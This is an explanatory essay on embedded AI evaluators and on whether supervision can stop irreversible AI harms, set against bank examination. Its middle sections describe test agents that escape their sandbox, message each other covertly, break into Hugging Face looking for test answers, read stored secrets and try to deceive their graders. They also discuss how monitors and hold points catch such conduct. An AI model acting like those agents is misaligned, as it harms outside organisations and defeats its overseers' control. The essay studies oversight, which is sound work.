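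Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

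The argument about risk is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because publication could harm even people who don't care about Anthropic's profits. It is also very convenient for Anthropic. Almost any good evidence of how AI speeds up research would help a competitor, so the argument could justify withholding most of what an outsider would need on this subject.

METR could make one finding only because it saw non-public documents. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but said the pace had not yet doubled. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report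 "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. A tester with a few days of API access before a launch could not have found either problem. However, METR published the review 16 weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic had released newer models by then.

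Anthropic let METR publish these disagreements just before it planned to list its shares. This is some evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism, but investors may welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic letting METR publish a finding that could reduce its sales, such as a serious flaw in a model that customers already use.

The October agreement could also change what METR publishes next. On a literal reading, data on headcount or benchmark scores fall outside the agreement's categories of customer data, privileged information and details of architecture, so METR should be able to publish much more if it repeated the study under the new terms. If Anthropic again removed most of the key evidence, those categories would have proved much wider than they sounded.

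### METR's dependence on access

METR is funded by donations and doesn't need the companies' money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. AI companies give it free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This has some value to METR, but far less than access to unreleased models and internal records, which it can't buy elsewhere.

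METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies in early 2026, that its need for good working relationships affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It offered companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

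Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice. The high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying, because readers can't tell what a tougher evaluator would have got published. METR stands by its conclusions, and its public disagreement with Anthropic in November shows that it will contradict a company it depends on. The risk may be greater for evaluators with less money and weaker reputations, since companies would find METR the hardest to replace.

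Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Published minimum terms that applied to every evaluator would reduce the pressure to write a gentler report in exchange for better access. The day before its agreement with Anthropic, METR proposed some of these terms, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access.

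### Trade secrets and security

The companies' main worry, a reasonable one, is that an embedded evaluator will carry secrets to a rival. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who has seen how one company trains its models can't forget it while advising the other. They can leak an idea without copying a file, for instance by asking a question that reveals what the first company has tried.

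Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed two safeguards. Company staff could watch the evaluators at work, or evaluators embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time. Either would make the evaluation worse. An employee is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of a company observer. The ban is easier to accept if it applies to individuals, because an organisation could still send separate teams. But evaluators would still find it harder to compare how two companies handle the same danger. In banking, such comparisons were one of the better ways to spot a lenient judgement.

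METR already restricts what its own staff know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Similar restrictions could separate METR's team at Anthropic from its team at OpenAI. A few senior people could see both teams' conclusions but not the technical details behind them.

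Attackers can also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents show that evaluators attract attackers, as one would expect of a small nonprofit that knows about several developers' unreleased models. Company laptops and on-site work reduce this risk because the evaluator doesn't need to keep copies of secrets on its own systems.

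The same information is often both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes models more capable but harder to monitor, the developer will want to hide it because of the capability gain, and outsiders will want to know about it because of the monitoring problem. Under the 2026 agreements, the company decides how much to reveal, though METR can object in public. An independent referee with access to the full report could settle such disputes without publishing the secret.

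### How close is METR to a bank examiner?

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners at the largest banks. The comparison fits on daily access, because METR's staff have desks and computers inside the company, can talk to the people who assess risk, and can follow a problem for longer than a visiting tester could.

It is weaker on what evaluators may see. Bank examiners, for example, read customers' loan files. Without customer data, METR would have to rely on Anthropic's own summaries to learn how people use its models. Federal law also lets a bank show privileged documents to its supervisor without losing the right to withhold them from others. METR is a private body, so Anthropic could lose that right by sharing such documents with it. Solving this would probably require a statute.

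Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank supervision "works against" Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In 2014, the New York Fed assigned an average of about 22 people to each of the largest firms it supervised, nearly four times METR's team of six. Those banks were also much larger than Anthropic, so the difference in staffing is less serious than it looks. The lack of established procedure may be the bigger handicap. METR has to work out what to look for at Anthropic without the manuals and experienced colleagues that teach a new bank examiner to recognize a badly run bank.

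METR can tell the public more than examiners can, since examiners' findings are normally secret. It was able to disclose that Anthropic's public report had understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

Different things threaten the independence of bank examiners and METR. Banks can't choose their examiners, but many examiners may hope to work for a bank one day. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep METR or to replace it with someone equally demanding, so it could end the arrangement after a critical report. That would look bad and prompt questions from investors and officials, especially while embedded evaluators are in the news, so the threat is probably weaker now than it would be in a few years.

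The largest difference is that a bank examiner's agency can force the bank to fix a problem the examiner finds. If METR reports a problem and Anthropic thinks METR is wrong, Anthropic can publish a reply and change nothing.

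## Can supervision prevent harm that cannot be undone?

A supervisor with the power to stop a company still has to use it before the damage becomes permanent. Bank examiners and aviation regulators learned much of what they know from failures, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and the two 737 MAX crashes. The crashes were terrible, but the FAA could still ground the fleet and Boeing could still fix the software. Supervisors can learn this way only if society survives the failure and can correct its cause, which might not be possible with some AI failures.

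This objection applies to learning from harm after it has happened. A supervisor can also act on warnings, but this prevents harm only if the warnings come early enough.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. They found that when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, because whoever waits can still act on the information. Another economist, Claude Henry, reached a similar result the same year and showed that a planner who considers only average outcomes will make irreversible choices too often.

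Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is a 90% chance that publication brings benefits worth 100 and a 10% chance that it does damage worth 400. Publishing now is worth 50 on average (90 minus 40). If three months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90, waiting is worth 81 (90% of 90). Now suppose the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it after damage of only 40. Releasing it at once is then worth 86 (90 minus 4), which is better than waiting.

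Waiting is worthwhile in the first case only because the tests reveal the answer. If nobody knows more after three months, the developer has lost 10 without any benefit.

Building on this work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when harm may be irreversible, regulators should be willing to give something up to keep their options open. He also argues that they should take catastrophic outcomes seriously even when they can't say how likely those are. But he warns that precautions can cause irreversible harm too. In AI, a pause might delay a medicine for patients who can't wait.

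In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly through trial and error, by making small mistakes and correcting them. If a rule forbids any trial until someone has proved it safe, people never gain the knowledge that would have protected them. He preferred prevention only where people can predict a danger well.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, applies a similar idea to AI companies' safety practices. Companies would adopt rough commitments early and revise them often, because research alone could easily take decades to mature. This makes sense as long as a weak first version can't lead to a disaster. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, are less confident that it can't. They point out that models were already approaching the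 danger thresholds companies had set for themselves, and argue that society must learn to refuse some releases.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". Harms that are both are the most worrying for supervisors, who would have no time to respond and no way to repair the damage afterwards.

### How much time is enough

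A supervisor can prevent an irreversible harm only if:

*time from the first visible sign to the irreversible step > time to detect + time to escalate + time to decide + time to act*

Detection ends when a person or a program notices the sign, and escalation ends when the news reaches someone with the power to stop the work. That person must then decide, and staff must carry out the decision. If the harm itself is the first sign, no supervisor can act in time to prevent it.

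Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had seven months to finish an agreement they had already begun to draft, but they did not finish it.

Regulators can also try to lengthen the time available. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave a company's network gives everyone longer to notice a theft.

### Five cases

Once a developer uploads a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot undo the release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that people discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely. Only review before launch can prevent such harm in time, and a supervisor who can forbid the upload is in effect conducting that review. A supervisor could make the decision better informed,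 though, if the developer first had to offer the model online for a few months, while it could still withdraw it. Neither review before launch nor supervision works across borders. Transformer found no evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tested its v3.2 model for dangers before publishing the weights in late 2025.

Thieves can steal a model's weights during training, long before any review before launch. Copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but only 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A supervisor might stop the slower theft, but only automatic controls could stop the faster one. The supervisor would therefore help mainly by checking beforehand that those controls exist and work.

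Dangerous biological knowledge spreads faster still, because a model answers within seconds, and nobody can make the user forget the answer. A review before launch can require working safeguards. According to Newman and colleagues, Anthropic found as early as May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, and it added protections against jailbreaks. A supervisor can still help after launch. Turning an answer into a weapon takes laboratory work, probably for weeks or months, so the police may have time to intervene if the developer notices the conversation. But the review matters more here, because the supervisor depends on someone spotting one conversation among millions.

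An AI agent that goes outside its limits usually needs hours or days to do serious damage, so a supervisor may be able to stop it in time. A company can undo some of that damage by changing its passwords, but it can't retrieve copied files. Review before launch won't prevent the damage if the agent is still in testing or used only internally.

A flawed model that helps to train its successor probably leaves the most time to intervene. Training takes weeks or months, and the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint as long as it still has one it trusts. The damage becomes permanent if the successor inherits the flaw, hides it and gains enough access to resist correction. A review before launch would probably come too late. An embedded supervisor would have time to act, but the flaw may produce no visible sign, in which case neither approach helps.

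### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an agent acting outside its limits. OpenAI's technical report on it gives the times of many events to the minute.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents could not reach the internet directly, but they could fetch software from an internal package server. They used that server to leave messages for one another, then found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold the answers.

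The table measures each event from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first gave the agents secret data.

| Date | Event | Time before or after |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, OpenAI staff notice an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue | 2 weeks before |
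| 5 July | Staff find that agents control the package server and take it offline | 5 days before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests | About 4 days before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days before |
| 10 July | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face credentials | 19 hours before |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 2 days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 days after |
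| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 9 days after |

OpenAI had enough time to act, since its monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the breach and responders traced the activity to the right internal test. The response failed at the later steps. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, and the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board even after the server failed in early July.

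A supervisor receiving the same alerts might have made the same mistake, since signs of hacking are normal during a hacking test. Supervision is more likely to have made a difference at the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over a server. A supervisor with no stake in finishing the test could have refused to let it resume until OpenAI explained how the agents had worked together.

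Review before launch would not have helped. The model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and outsiders had already reviewed the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A reviewer who tested the customer version would therefore rarely have seen the behaviour.

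Hugging Face had much less time. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* relays OpenAI's finding that the agents gained administrator control of several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face took two days to end the attack after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the staff's requests to analyse the attack because the requests contained real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and did in hours what would usually take days. Nobody could switch the model off or stop Hugging Face from using it, which is also why published weights are hard to control.

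A second measurement comes from 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about odd activity on the package server. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

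A response time of five and a half hours could have limited the Hugging Face attack, because the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from the first leak to running their own commands. It was too slow on 19 July, when the agents reached the secrets in under three hours. OpenAI could replace those secrets, but it could not have recalled a copy of a model's weights.

### The failures nobody noticed

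The Hugging Face breach makes detection look easier than it is, because alerts went off and the victim noticed. The break-ins by Anthropic's models began in April 2026, but the company did not disclose them until 30 July, at least three months later. Most of that delay apparently occurred because nobody was looking. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare break-in for a similar reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during tests.

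All these organisations survived, and the companies learned from what happened. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack doubts this will continue. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". One reason to take the warning seriously is that the agents were so open. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to deceive the software that graded them, but they wrote about it plainly in their chain of thought and made little effort to fool human reviewers. If a later model hid its reasoning, a supervisor could lose the first visible sign of deception, and responding faster would not make up for that.

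### Stopping work before a launch

The strongest reply to the objection is that a supervisor with the power to halt training or internal use can act earlier than any review before launch. OpenAI's report contains some evidence that a supervisor would have something to see at that stage. When the company reviewed a training run behind the research prototype, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as training went on. OpenAI found this only in retrospect, but the records existed while the run was under way.

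The power to halt is most useful at fixed hold points, where work stops until someone approves the next stage. The developer would have to justify continuing, as it would at a launch gate, but much earlier and more than once. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) already proposed that developers prepare a safety case for decisions to train a model as well as to deploy it.

In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a version of this idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers must produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how it would work:

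- The documents cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model, and how it monitors it.
- A colleague from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
- The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
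- If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The automatic pause and the plan for new problems could have made a difference in July. An administrator-level break-in on 5 July would have undermined any claim that the test environment was secure, so OpenAI would have had to stop and make a new case. However, the agents escaped during evaluations, and the September proposal mainly concerns training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, partly closes this gap. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also says frontier training should take place without live internet access.

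OpenAI would show the documents to internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to check them, but everyone with a veto over a run works for the company. A public supervisor could also hold a veto without changing much else in the scheme, but it would have to decide quickly. The Commerce Department took three days after launch to restrict Claude Fable 5, which would be far too slow for some of the cases above. One solution is to have the run pause automatically and give the supervisor power only over the restart, so that a slow decision delays the company but doesn't let the danger grow.

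It is unclear what evidence should be enough to restart. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the safety assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan find significant limitations in the safety cases that AI researchers have developed so far. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure OpenAI's scheme would be enough but thinks it would be far better than present practice if the company really carried it out. That seems fair, because even a flawed safety case is more useful written down, where critics can challenge it, than left unstated, provided nobody treats it as proof.

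Regulators would also have to decide where the hold points go. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on levels of ability that none of them will pass until monitoring has improved by a set amount. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed such limits eight days later.

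Developers can track perplexity throughout training. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that figures from different companies are hard to compare and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its own internal code. An embedded supervisor could check the figures by running that code. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

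### What a pause costs

Training is easier to pause than most industrial processes, because the developer can save a checkpoint and continue from it later. A mistaken pause is therefore mostly reversible, but the harm from continuing by mistake may not be. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, a supervisor should be willing to pause a run on fairly weak evidence if it uses the pause to learn more.

Recent pauses suggest that companies can use the time. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but fixing that many was a good use of the delay.

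Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. Fourteen days is enough for a planned set of tests but much shorter than the three months that Anthropic's earlier break-ins went unreported. A supervisor could make the wait more useful by agreeing with the company beforehand on which tests it must finish and which results would extend the wait.

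Pauses and monitoring take time and computing power. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would keep a cautious company from losing ground to its rivals. A supervisor with authority over all the companies could set such standards, but only within its own country.

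### Measuring the response

Much of this dispute is about times that companies could measure. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. An hour would be a great improvement on the five and a half hours of 19 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the company would handle a different one.

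Unannounced drills would provide better evidence. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* noted with approval that OpenAI's early safety plans included "safety drills". A supervisor could release a harmless agent that simulates a break-in, then record when the first sign appeared, when someone noticed it, when a person with authority heard about it, when that person decided what to do, and when the last copy of the agent stopped. Some drills should take place at weekends, because the Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday and OpenAI's alerts of 5 and 19 July both came on Sundays.

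Passing a few drills would prove little. If a company passed 20 in a row, its true failure rate could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to pass about 60 in a row to bring that limit below 5%. The slowest responses also matter more than the average, because a single late response may be enough to allow irreversible harm.

Real incidents would show whether the drills were realistic. Investigators need far more than a company's summary to find the first visible sign of trouble. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then compare the time a company had to respond with the time it took.

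If companies' slowest responses are regularly faster than the fastest known attacks, lawmakers could reasonably rely on supervision for agents in testing and internal use. Otherwise, a developer should need approval before it starts a test that could get out of control.
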